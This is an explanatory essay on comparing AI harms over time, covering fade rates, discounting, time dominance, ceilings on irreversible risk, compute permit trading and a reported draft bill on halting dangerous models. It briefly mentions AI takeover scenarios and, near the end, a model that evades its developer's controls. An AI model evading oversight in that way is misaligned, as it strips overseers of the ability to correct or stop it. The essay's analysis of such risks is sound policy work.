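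It also compares the harm only in that year. At a fade rate of 2 percent, an activity that adds 3 units a year eventually does as much yearly harm as a single act that permanently causes 150 units a year. But the single act does its full yearly harm from the start, so over the long run it causes 7,500 more units in total.

The climate conversions also have the advantage that both gases affect one measurable quantity, temperature. Fabricated articles and a captured court share no such quantity, so an analyst would still need to decide how much of one kind of harm equals a given amount of the other.

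### What lasts in five AI cases

After a developer releases a model's weights, copies and modified versions accumulate, and nobody can recall them. But criminals may switch to a better model when somebody releases one, and the older release then adds little harm.

The fade rate also depends on how people use the model. Banks and email providers can learn to block the phishing messages that an old model writes. Instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous until there is a vaccine or a good way to detect the disease. If a release does 10 units of harm in its first year and the harm fades by 50 percent a year, the undiscounted total is 20 units. At 5 percent, it is 200. Download counts show that copies survive, but estimating the fade rate requires evidence of how long people keep using an old model for attacks.

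False or low-quality text and images made by AI accumulate in the web pages that developers collect to train new models. Some pages disappear each year, but models trained on the rest can repeat the errors on new pages. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes this kind of feedback, in which systems build on and amplify one another's mistakes.

Suppose websites remove 10 percent of the false material each year, but models add copies equal to 8 percent of it. The total then shrinks by only 2 percent a year, so it lasts five times as long as it would without the copying. If models added more than websites removed, the total would grow even after people stopped adding to it.

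Developers can use archives from before AI text was common, though these contain nothing about later events. They can also filter newer material, but Kasirzadeh notes that no method of telling fabricated content from real is entirely reliable. Researchers could measure the net fade rate by following a sample of false claims for several years and counting the copies.

If an algorithm wrongly stops thousands of welfare payments, people may still distrust the welfare office after it switches the algorithm off. The office can compensate them and let them appeal to a human official, but some may never apply for help again.

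Kasirzadeh cites research that found a correlation between AI surveillance and self-censorship in several societies. This is evidence of harm while the surveillance continues, but it doesn't show how long people stay cautious afterwards. The size of an effect can also be unclear. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) judged it plausible that disinformation campaigns had so far done little to change election results.

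Early surveys could also make the damage look more temporary than it is. Suppose lost trust does 3 units of harm a year. Two of these units fade at 20 percent a year as most people forget, and the third fades at 1 percent a year because the victims remember. After ten years, the yearly harm is down to about 1.2 units. An analyst who fitted a single fade rate to that decline would get about 9 percent a year and estimate the total harm at 32 units, when the true total is 110.

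**Entrenched power.** A government that uses AI to watch its opponents may gain control over more courts, newspapers and police forces each year, leaving fewer people able to remove it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside extinction. This definition sets the fade rate at zero, but an analyst assessing a real government has to estimate the rate.

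Past regimes have ended through revolts, lost wars, economic failure and quarrels over succession. Bales observes that the world has always had several centres of power, and that even after the Cold War other countries and companies could check the United States. An outside rival gives a regime one more way to fall. But many past rulers fell when soldiers or officials stopped obeying, and a ruler whose police and administration were largely automated would depend on fewer people. Historical records are therefore useful for estimating the fade rate of a regime that still needs human support, but much less useful for one that doesn't.

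A single event can cause extinction without harms accumulating first, and nobody would be left to reverse it. Grey and Segerie add that people couldn't learn from the mistake, so only prevention helps.

Yet the expected loss from extinction is finite if humanity would have died out eventually anyway. With the Stern Review's background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, extinction today would eliminate an expected 1,000 years of human life on Earth. The same hazard limits the harm from a dictatorship, which can last no longer than humanity does. An irreversible harm can therefore have a fade rate, k, above zero, because k depends on how long the difference from the baseline lasts.

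### When each addition does more harm

The formulas so far assume that each additional unit of damage does the same harm, no matter how much has already accumulated. Climate metrics assume this too. Cain and colleagues point out that these metrics all treat the climate's response as linear so that the effects of different emissions can be added up.

The assumption is only approximate even for methane. Smith and colleagues note that an extra tonne causes less warming when emissions are already high. Similarly, each additional instance of some AI harms could do less damage. The millionth fake video may fool fewer people than the thousandth because viewers have stopped believing videos.

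Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative path to existential catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse. Writers on existential risk usually imagine a decisive event instead, such as a takeover by an AI far more capable than people.

The example is a thought experiment set in 2040. By then, AI has automated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices give criminals a way into people's homes and national infrastructure. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source start rioting, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars, though a healthier society might have survived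 the same blackout.

Kasirzadeh argues that accumulated damage also weakens a society's ability to correct itself. In the formula, this means the fade rate falls as the stock of damage grows. Suppose a country adds 3 units of damage and repairs 2 percent of the stock each year. The stock approaches 150 units, so it never reaches a collapse threshold of 160. But if the country can repair only 1 percent a year once the stock passes 100 units, in about year 55, the stock then rises toward 300 units. It crosses the threshold in about year 91, even though yearly damage is still 3 units.

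No fixed amount of harm per unit is right near the threshold. If a collapse causes 10,000 units of harm, the addition that triggers it by taking the stock from 159.5 to 160.5 does far more harm than an identical addition in year 10. But the early damage that hasn't been repaired was just as necessary for the collapse, so attributing the whole loss to the last act would wrongly imply that everyone who acted earlier did almost no harm.

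Bales makes a related claim that when different harms occur together, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, their combined harm can be much greater than the sum of their separate harms. Suppose that a total damage of S does S + S²/100 units of harm a year, and that disinformation and cyberattacks each contribute 50 units of damage. Either alone does 75 units of harm, but together they do 200. Removing either one therefore prevents 125 units, and adding the two reductions gives 250, which is more than the total harm. A regulator has to compare packages of measures, because scoring each measure separately would count part of the harm twice.

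Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. This explains well how a collapse could spread, but it is a weak argument that the collapse would be permanent. Connected economies may also recover faster, because undamaged regions can send help. Grey and Segerie count the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as a recoverable catastrophe, and cite an argument that an unrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

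Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions will combine. Kasirzadeh replies that this is a reason to monitor them and build simulations, but doesn't estimate where any threshold lies. The argument gives a regulator good reason to distrust a total that simply adds up small harms, but not the numbers needed to calculate a better one.

### Ranking harms that never end

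An analyst who does not discount, set a cutoff or assume any fading can still rank some permanent harms using the overtaking criterion, which the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed. Under this criterion, one path of harm is worse than another if its cumulative total eventually becomes larger and stays larger.

By this criterion, the damage to the courts is worse than the fraud, because its total passes 100 units after about 33 years and stays above it. If two court systems suffer the same permanent damage from different dates, the criterion ranks the earlier damage as worse, because its total is always higher. But it also ranks every steady permanent harm above every temporary one. Permanent damage of a thousandth of a unit a year ranks as worse than a temporary catastrophe of 20,000 units, even though its total takes 20 million years to catch up.

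The criterion sometimes fails to rank two policies. Suppose one policy causes 2 units of harm every year, while another causes 3 in the first year, none in the second, and then alternates between 4 and 0. Over the first four years, the running totals are 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first policy and 3, 3, 7 and 7 for the second. The policy with the higher total changes every year, forever, so neither counts as worse.

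An analyst can use the overtaking criterion to compare harms, but not to build an aggregate harm metric. Such a metric would have to give every endless path a number that preserves the overtaking order, and Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no function can do this.

The difficulty goes beyond this one criterion. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, prove that no function from endless streams of welfare to numbers can meet two conditions that most people would accept:

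- **Pareto:** if one generation is better off and no generation is worse off, the score must rise.
- **Intergenerational equity:** if two generations swap their levels of welfare, the score must stay the same.

Earlier work had shown that no function could meet these conditions together with continuity, which requires similar streams to get similar scores. Basu and Mitra show that no function can meet these conditions even without continuity.

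The impossibility can be proved with welfare levels of only 0 and 1. The proof starts with a numbered list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For any number z between 0 and 1, it defines a stream in which generation n gets 1 if the nth fraction is below z, and 0 otherwise. Raising one of the zeros to 1 has to raise the score, so each z has a gap between the stream's scores before and after the change.

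The stream for a larger number, z′, gives 1 to infinitely many more generations. After at most one swap, everyone in the z′ stream does at least as well as in the improved z stream, and some do better, so the gap for z′ lies entirely above the gap for z. Every number between 0 and 1 must therefore have its own gap, and none of these gaps overlap. But each gap contains a fraction, and there are fewer fractions than numbers between 0 and 1, so no such function exists.

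Therefore, no metric for endless harms can satisfy both equity and Pareto while giving every path a score. Discounting violates equity because moving a harm to a later generation lowers the total. A finite horizon violates Pareto because preventing a death after the cutoff doesn't change the score, and it also violates equity between people on either side of the cutoff. The overtaking criterion satisfies both conditions but doesn't give every path a score.

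Graciela Chichilnisky, an economist, proposed a compromise in 1996. Her criterion adds a discounted total to a separate term for what happens in the very long run. For harms that settle at a steady level, one can write it as:

score = discounted total + b × long-run yearly harm

The number b sets how much the distant future counts. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the invented catastrophe (harm B) has a discounted total of 163 units, and the damage to the courts has a total of 100. Only the damage to the courts continues in the long run, at 3 units a year, so it ranks first if b is more than about 21 years. Permanent and temporary harms thus get finite scores on the same scale, and no discount rate can make a permanent harm negligible.

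The discounted part still treats generations unequally, as we would expect from Basu and Mitra's theorem. A more practical problem is that the long-run term counts only harm that never fades. Permanent damage of 3 units a year gets the full extra weight, while damage that starts at the same level but fades by 0.1 percent a year gets none. With b at 100 years, the permanent damage would score 400 and the fading damage 97, even though we could not distinguish them using evidence from a few decades.

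### Effects that later events cancel

These problems disappear if every harm has some constant chance of ending each year, however small, and its yearly size stays below some fixed limit. The total is then finite, but it depends heavily on the chance of ending. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney builds a model around this chance to test whether our inability to predict the far future is a good reason to give it little weight.

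Tarsney considers actions that try to put the world into a better state that lasts, such as one in which humanity has avoided extinction. Later events can remove the difference that the action made. A second catastrophe might kill everyone after all. Or an action might fail, and later events might bring about the better state anyway. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper uses Tarsney's name for both, exogenous nullifying events. If they occur at a steady rate of k a year, the expected gain from the action is:

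gain = p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−kt) dt

Here p is how much the action raises the probability of the better state, and v(t) is how much better that state is in year t. If v is constant, the gain is p × v / k, the same formula as for a fading harm without discounting.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Research would slightly lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next thousand years. Tarsney deliberately chooses a low estimate of this reduction, 2 in 100 trillion. The $1 million pays for 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in that time, so the estimate implies that all of humanity's work together could reduce the risk by one percentage point.

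In the version of the model where humanity eventually settles other star systems, the research is a better choice than the health programmes if nullifying events happen less than about once in 7,400 years. Some estimates of the danger are much higher. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50 percent chance of surviving this century, which is a hazard of about 0.7 percent a year. If that hazard never fell, the health programmes would be the better choice.

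The result is very different if humanity stays on Earth. If eight billion people each gain one healthy year per year, a p of 2 in 100 trillion is worth 0.00016 healthy years annually. The research would then match the health programmes only if nullifying events happened about once in 60 million years.

The assumed value of p matters even more. Tarsney cites an estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which makes p at least one in 10 million for each $1 million. At that value, the research gains 800 healthy years annually, even if everyone stays on Earth, and catches up with the health programmes after 12.5 years. Tarsney warns against taking any of these estimates too seriously. The estimates of p differ by a factor of five million, so uncertainty about whether the research works at all can outweigh uncertainty about how long its effects last.

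Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future holds up if people simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, which a person could reasonably refuse to act on.

The model also applies to attempts to improve political institutions or moral values. Later events can probably undo these improvements more easily than the prevention of extinction, which only another catastrophe is likely to undo. For example, a new government can repeal a law that protects courts from AI surveillance. One reader in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, an online discussion of an earlier version, concluded that existential risks other than extinction should get slightly lower priority.

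If later events cancel the court law at a rate of 5 percent a year and the prevention of extinction at 0.1 percent, the law's benefits last 20 years on average and those of preventing extinction last 1,000. With equal chances of success, the law would need to do 50 times as much good each year to be worth as much. Historians could estimate the first rate from how long similar laws have lasted, but Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts covering more than a century that anyone could use to check a guess about the second.

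## Comparing risks without a single horizon or rate

Officials who can't agree on a time horizon or a discount rate may still agree on a ranking. If one wants to discount at 2 percent and another at 5 percent, their dispute has no practical effect as long as the same harm ranks first at both rates. Economists have worked out when people with different time weights must agree on a ranking, mainly for comparing investments. Applying their results to AI risks is not an established practice.

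### When every time weight gives the same ranking

If harm X's running total is at least as large as harm Y's at every date, then X is at least as bad as Y under every weighting that never counts later harm more than earlier harm. These weightings include every horizon, every constant discount rate of zero or more, and schedules like the UK Treasury's, in which the discount rate declines but the weight keeps falling. Economists call the result time dominance. It goes back to a 1980 paper by Bøhren and Hansen and to Ekern's *Time Dominance Efficiency Analysis* (1981).

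X can dominate Y even if Y does more harm in some years:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from X | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Harm from Y | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Running total, X | 6 | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| Running total, Y | 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

Foster and Mitra (2003), in *Ranking Investment Projects*, give a short proof, which amounts to treating any weight that never rises as a mixture of horizons. Take the weights 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. They are the same as one tenth of a horizon that ends after year 0, two tenths of one that ends after year 1, one tenth of one that ends after year 2, and six tenths of one that ends after year 3. The weighted total is therefore the same mixture of running totals. If D_t is X's lead over Y in the running total at year t, and n is the last year, X's lead in the weighted total is:

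lead = (w_0 − w_1) × D_0 + (w_1 − w_2) × D_1 + … + w_n × D_n

In the example this is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 0, or 0.4. Because the weights never rise, no bracket is negative. If no D_t is negative either, the lead can't be negative. Conversely, if Y's running total is ahead at some date, a horizon that ends on that date ranks Y as worse, so only the full test guarantees agreement.

*Financial Measurement of Capital Investments* gives a reason to consider only weights that never rise. It derives a similar restriction from a few rules for ranking investments: more money in any period is better, the same total is better if it arrives sooner, the ranking of two investments depends only on the difference between them, and the ranking is continuous. The only method that fits these rules is present value with positive interest rates, which may differ from period to period. The rules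 don't determine how high the rates are. Many people would reject the timing rule for deaths and count a death in any year equally, but time dominance also covers equal weights.

It doesn't cover a long economic collapse, in which a pound lost later can matter more than a pound lost now. If weights can rise over time, Foster and Mitra show that X is certain to rank as worse than Y only if it does at least as much harm as Y in every year.

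None of the three invented harms dominates another. The fraud (A) starts with the largest running total, but both of the others overtake it. The catastrophe (B) adds nothing until year 30, then has a larger total than the damaged institution (C) until C catches up about a century later. To dominate both of the others, C would have to do at least 13.3 units of harm a year instead of 3, so that its running total reached 400 by year 30.

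Better forecasts can sometimes help people agree on which risk is worse. If the catastrophe could happen at any time over the next sixty years, instead of only in year 30, its running total of harm would exceed the institution's from the start until year 133. The Treasury limits calculations to 125 years. Within that limit, the catastrophe would be worse under any weights that never rise over time, so officials could rank the two harms without agreeing on which of those weights to use.

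### Break-even dates and rates

When neither harm dominates, an analyst can report where the ranking changes. Foster and Mitra recommend that anyone who evaluates a project at one discount rate also report whether the result survives at others. For the three invented harms, the break-even points are:

| Comparison | By horizon, without discounting | By discount rate, without a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
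| Fraud (A) and institution (C) | A is worse up to 33 years, C after that | A is worse above 3.6 percent, C below |
| Fraud (A) and catastrophe (B) | A is worse up to 30 years, B after that | A is worse above 5.5 percent, B below |
| Catastrophe (B) and institution (C) | B is worse between 30 and 133 years | B is worse between about 1.0 and 7.8 percent |

Suppose a regulator can prevent only one of these three harms, each would cost the same to prevent, and it chooses to prevent the fraud. It is then acting as if the discount rate were above 5.5 percent or the horizon were shorter than 30 years. At 5.5 percent, one unit of harm today counts as much as 5.2 units in year 30. People who have never thought about discount rates can have an opinion on whether that ratio is reasonable.

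At a flat discount rate of 3.5 percent, the Treasury's long-standing main rate, the fraud and the institution are close to break-even, so a regulator shouldn't use the discounted totals to decide between them. It would do better to get a more accurate estimate of either harm.

The ranking of the catastrophe and the institutional harm reverses at two different discount rates, so lowering the rate doesn't always favor the harm people think of as more distant. The American government's rates of 3 and 7 percent both fall between these two break-even rates, so an agency that has to use both will find the catastrophe worse at each.

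Of the three harms, the catastrophe ranks first at every discount rate from about 1.0 to 5.5 percent. Officials who prefer different rates within that range can move on to the other assumptions, which may matter more. If the chance of the catastrophe were 1 percent instead of 2, the institution would be worse than the catastrophe at every constant discount rate. A horizon between 30 and 67 years would still put the catastrophe ahead, so the institution would not have time dominance, but people who reject cutoffs would have no reason to disagree about which of the two is worse.

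An analyst who uses both a discount rate and a cutoff has to report how the break-even value of one depends on the other. At a 3 percent discount rate, for example, the date when the institution overtakes the fraud moves from year 33 to year 67.

### When people also disagree about risk

These comparisons treat a 2 percent chance of 20,000 units as equal to 400 units for certain. Someone who especially wants to avoid disasters would not accept that. In *Spaces for agreement*, Dietz and Matei (2013) look for rankings that people can share even if they disagree about risk as well as time. They had the argument over Stern's climate review in mind. They expected such arguments to continue because people differ in their values and the evidence conflicts.

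Applied to harms, their basic test compares the expected number of years, up to a given date, in which yearly harm exceeds a given level. If this number is at least as high for X as for Y at every level and every date, then X is worse for everyone who dislikes harm and gives later harm less weight, whatever their attitude to risk.

Few AI risks would pass this test against a possible catastrophe. Even if the institution did 13.3 units of harm a year, it would never do more than 14 in any year, while there is a 2 percent chance that the catastrophe causes a year with 20,000. A person who cares enough about extreme years could still put the catastrophe first.

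The test can also fail because of preferences that hardly anyone has. Dietz and Matei repeat an example of a choice between one dollar for certain and a gamble that pays 50 cents with a probability of 1 percent and a million dollars otherwise. Almost everyone would take the gamble, but the strict test can't rank the two options because somebody might get no benefit from money beyond the first dollar.

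They therefore allow small violations. In one of their examples, an investment falls behind its rival only in the worst quarter of cases and only in two early periods, and the shortfall is 4 percent of the total gap between the two. Ignoring this shortfall excludes only people with extreme preferences. Researchers can identify extreme preferences about money by finding gambles that every participant in a laboratory accepts, but those gambles are a poor guide to preferences about extinction. Someone who refuses to accept any increase in the chance of extinction in return for less fraud may be unusual but still reasonable.

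### Two horizons side by side

AI risk reports could easily copy the Environmental Defense Fund's proposal to publish two values for each greenhouse gas. A report with horizons of 20 and 100 years would rank the fraud first over 20 years and the catastrophe first over 100. Readers would see that the ranking depends on the time horizon, and the analyst would not need a discount rate.

The proposal works only if everyone has to publish the same pair. As Collins and colleagues point out, the IPCC's fifth assessment gave values for two measures at both 20 and 100 years and didn't recommend any of them. Methane's value ranged from 4 to 84, so a government could choose the number that suited it.

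Even a compulsory pair of horizons can hide an important harm. A report using 20 and 200 years would rank the fraud first at 20 and the institution first at 200, but it would not show that the catastrophe ranks first at every horizon between 30 and 133 years. Whoever picks the pair would still strongly influence the ranking. An analyst who can calculate both rankings already has the harm paths needed to calculate the break-even dates, which show when each harm ranks first.

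### Separate totals for passing and lasting harms

Another option is to list passing and lasting harms separately instead of adding them together. According to Collins and colleagues, an IPCC expert meeting in 2018 recommended that countries do this for short-lived climate pollutants instead of converting them with the 100-year global warming potential, at least until the IPCC had assessed the metrics again.

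For the invented harms, the account of passing harms would contain 100 units from the fraud and an expected 400 from the catastrophe. The catastrophe's deaths are permanent, but the 400 units already include the whole loss. The account of lasting harms would contain the institution's 3 units a year. Nobody would have to multiply those 3 units by an arbitrary number of years, and growing damage to the courts would be visible even if fraud fell sharply.

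Some harms would fit neither account. In the climate comparison, CFC-11, a gas that lasts about 52 years, is such a case. When Collins and colleagues compare one release of it with one release of carbon dioxide, its value falls from 5,500 in year 50 to 3,100 in year 100. When they compare a continuing flow with one release, its value rises from 370,000 to 610,000 years. Public distrust that takes decades to fade would be just as hard to place. An agency could also make either account look better by moving the boundary between them.

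Suppose a regulator could spend £1 million to prevent either 5 units of fraud or 0.1 units a year of permanent damage. The second option is better if permanent damage counts for more than 50 times its yearly amount, but the two accounts don't determine whether it should. Chichilnisky's criterion combines a discounted total with long-run harm using a weight of this kind, which someone still has to choose.

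### A ceiling on irreversible harm

A regulator could also limit irreversible harm instead of trying to price it. It would set a maximum probability, reject every option that exceeds it, and choose among the rest by their reversible harm. Suppose it is deciding how much freedom to give AI agents that hunt for fraudsters:

| Rule for the agents | Chance of irreversible harm per decade | Reversible harm |
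|---|---|---|
| Act without approval | 0.50% | 200 |
| Act under supervision | 0.09% | 500 |
| Act under supervision, with tight limits | 0.01% | 520 |

With a ceiling of 0.1 percent per decade, the regulator rules out agents that act without approval and chooses ordinary supervision. It doesn't have to add up the endless effects of an irreversible harm, so it needs no consequence horizon or discount rate for them.

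In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose something close to this for AI systems that automate AI research. Policy would target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harms, with thresholds that governments specify in advance. If AI research crossed a threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of the resulting slowdown would outweigh its downsides, but they recommend preparing for it anyway.

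A ceiling on the chance of irreversible harm can give strange results when that chance differs only slightly between options. In the table, ordinary supervision beats supervision with tight limits by 20 units of reversible harm, although its chance of irreversible harm is nine times as high, because differences below the ceiling are ignored. But the ceiling would exclude a rule with a 0.11 percent chance of irreversible harm even if it prevented nearly all fraud.

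The hardest part is choosing the ceiling. A ceiling of zero would forbid almost everything, and any higher ceiling requires a judgement about how much benefit justifies the risk. Compared with ordinary supervision, letting the agents act without approval would prevent 300 more units of reversible harm but add 0.41 percentage points to the chance of irreversible harm. A regulator who rejects that trade is treating irreversible harm as worse than about 73,000 units of reversible harm. The ceiling was supposed to avoid the need for such an exchange rate, but it still implies one that is harder to see.

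The ceiling also needs an occurrence window and a list of who shares it. A limit of 0.1 percent per decade allows about 1 percent over a century, while 0.1 percent per year allows nearly 10 percent. If twenty companies each ran an independent risk of 0.09 percent per decade, each would meet the per-decade limit, but their combined risk would be about 1.8 percent per decade.

Nobody can currently measure a chance of 0.09 percent, and a company just above the ceiling would have a strong reason to find a lower estimate. A ceiling therefore makes the most sense where the safer options cost little, because its exact level hardly matters there.

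### Why budgets and permits need one number

Partial rankings and ceilings leave some choices open, but a finance ministry has to divide the whole budget. If one office discounts at 7 percent and another at 3 percent, moving money between them might prevent more harm at no extra cost, and nobody could tell. A single set of weights lets the ministry compare how much harm the last pound spent in each office prevents. It also makes public the weights that a budget would otherwise only imply.

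Tradable permits need an exchange rate even more, because every trade uses it. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposed such permits for the computing power that companies use to train advanced models. The proposal is based on the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005 and covers emissions that have since fallen by roughly 47 percent.

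A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for each run and could trade them. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier, so a developer with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same computing power. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

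Computing power is not itself a harm, as Christoph acknowledges, so the comparison depends mostly on the multiplier. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, even further removed from risk than a model's capabilities are, and advises against using compute directly for high-stakes decisions.

Christoph doesn't specify how the multiplier should weight harms at different dates. Suppose two training runs use the same computing power, but one produces a model that would cause fraud and the other a model that would cause a catastrophe. If the multiplier were proportional to each model's total harm, discounted at 3 percent, the permits for one run of the fraud model would cover about half a run of the catastrophe model. At 7 percent, they would cover almost one and a half runs.

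A company could then cancel one fraud run and use its permits towards catastrophe runs. At 7 percent, it would replace every 72 units of harm with another 72. The same trade measured at 3 percent would replace 86 units with 239, nearly tripling the harm while every company complied with the cap.

Christoph compares the scheme to rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Banks can game those rules too, but he concludes that imperfect pricing is still better than no pricing. This is plausible if the price is modestly wrong, but less so if a defensible change in the discount rate reverses which model needs more permits. A regulator could reduce that danger by allowing trades only between models whose relative harm stays similar across the range of discount rates that people defend.

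### Who should set the parameters

Some parameters are forecasts and others are value judgements. Biologists and security researchers are better placed than voters to estimate when a pathogen might escape or how long stolen data stays useful, but their training gives them no special authority over how much a death in 2060 should count. In practice, forecasts and value judgements are hard to separate, because an expert who picks a short window to keep forecasts reliable may also exclude later deaths.

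Elected bodies have a better claim to make the value judgements, since voters can remove them. They can leave the forecasts to an expert agency. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework divides the work roughly this way. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop risk-based standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Unless Congress also specified the horizon and the time weight, the institute's staff would probably choose them.

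But people born in 2050 can't vote today, and legislators who face an election soon have a reason to prefer early benefits. Legislators may also fail to decide anything. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. A bill still needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

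Governments could also poll the public. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, while 67 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. These results show strong support for regulation, but they can't be used to set a discount rate, because a person worried about scams this year and a person worried about extinction in 2050 would give the same answers.

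A better survey would ask about the trade-offs that decide the ranking. For the fraud and the catastrophe, it could ask whether people would rather prevent 10 deaths this year or 52 deaths in thirty years. Those who would prevent the 10 deaths are discounting at more than 5.5 percent a year. The question would have to make clear that the later deaths are certain. Otherwise, some people would choose to prevent the earlier ones because they doubt the forecast, and an analyst who used their answers as a time weight would count that doubt twice.

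Whoever sets the parameters should do so before anyone scores a particular product, because developers can gain from a favourable horizon. With a five-year horizon, a model that adds only harm B scores zero and might need few permits. A company whose products mainly enable fraud would prefer a long horizon, because its harm would then look small beside a distant catastrophe. Müller and Spielkamp describe this second incentive when they complain that talk of extinction can distract from present victims.

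Developers also help write the rules. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill that would limit when the government could block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the danger would have to be "foreseeable, imminent", exceed either $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or badly hurt, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

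The money threshold, like any ceiling, creates a sharp cutoff. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* gives the example of a foreseeable risk of $900 million, which would not meet it. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the three categories leave out AI-powered fraud.

Requiring a danger to be "imminent" also sets a short time horizon. Under that requirement, a pathogen release that experts expected in thirty years would not justify blocking a model today, however many people the release might kill. If the company had published the model's weights in the meantime, nobody could recall them once the danger became imminent.

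Some reasons for the restriction have nothing to do with profit. Shutting down a product is a drastic power, and governments often reserve such powers for emergencies. The draft would also require testing, transparency and independent evaluation. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the proposal mirrors language in California laws, including SB 53. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a competing bill in the House.

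Under the draft, independent evaluators would decide whether a risk was imminent and report it to the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who wanted to be hired again might still prefer a narrow reading of "imminent", so the law would need to state the period in months or years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates criticized it.
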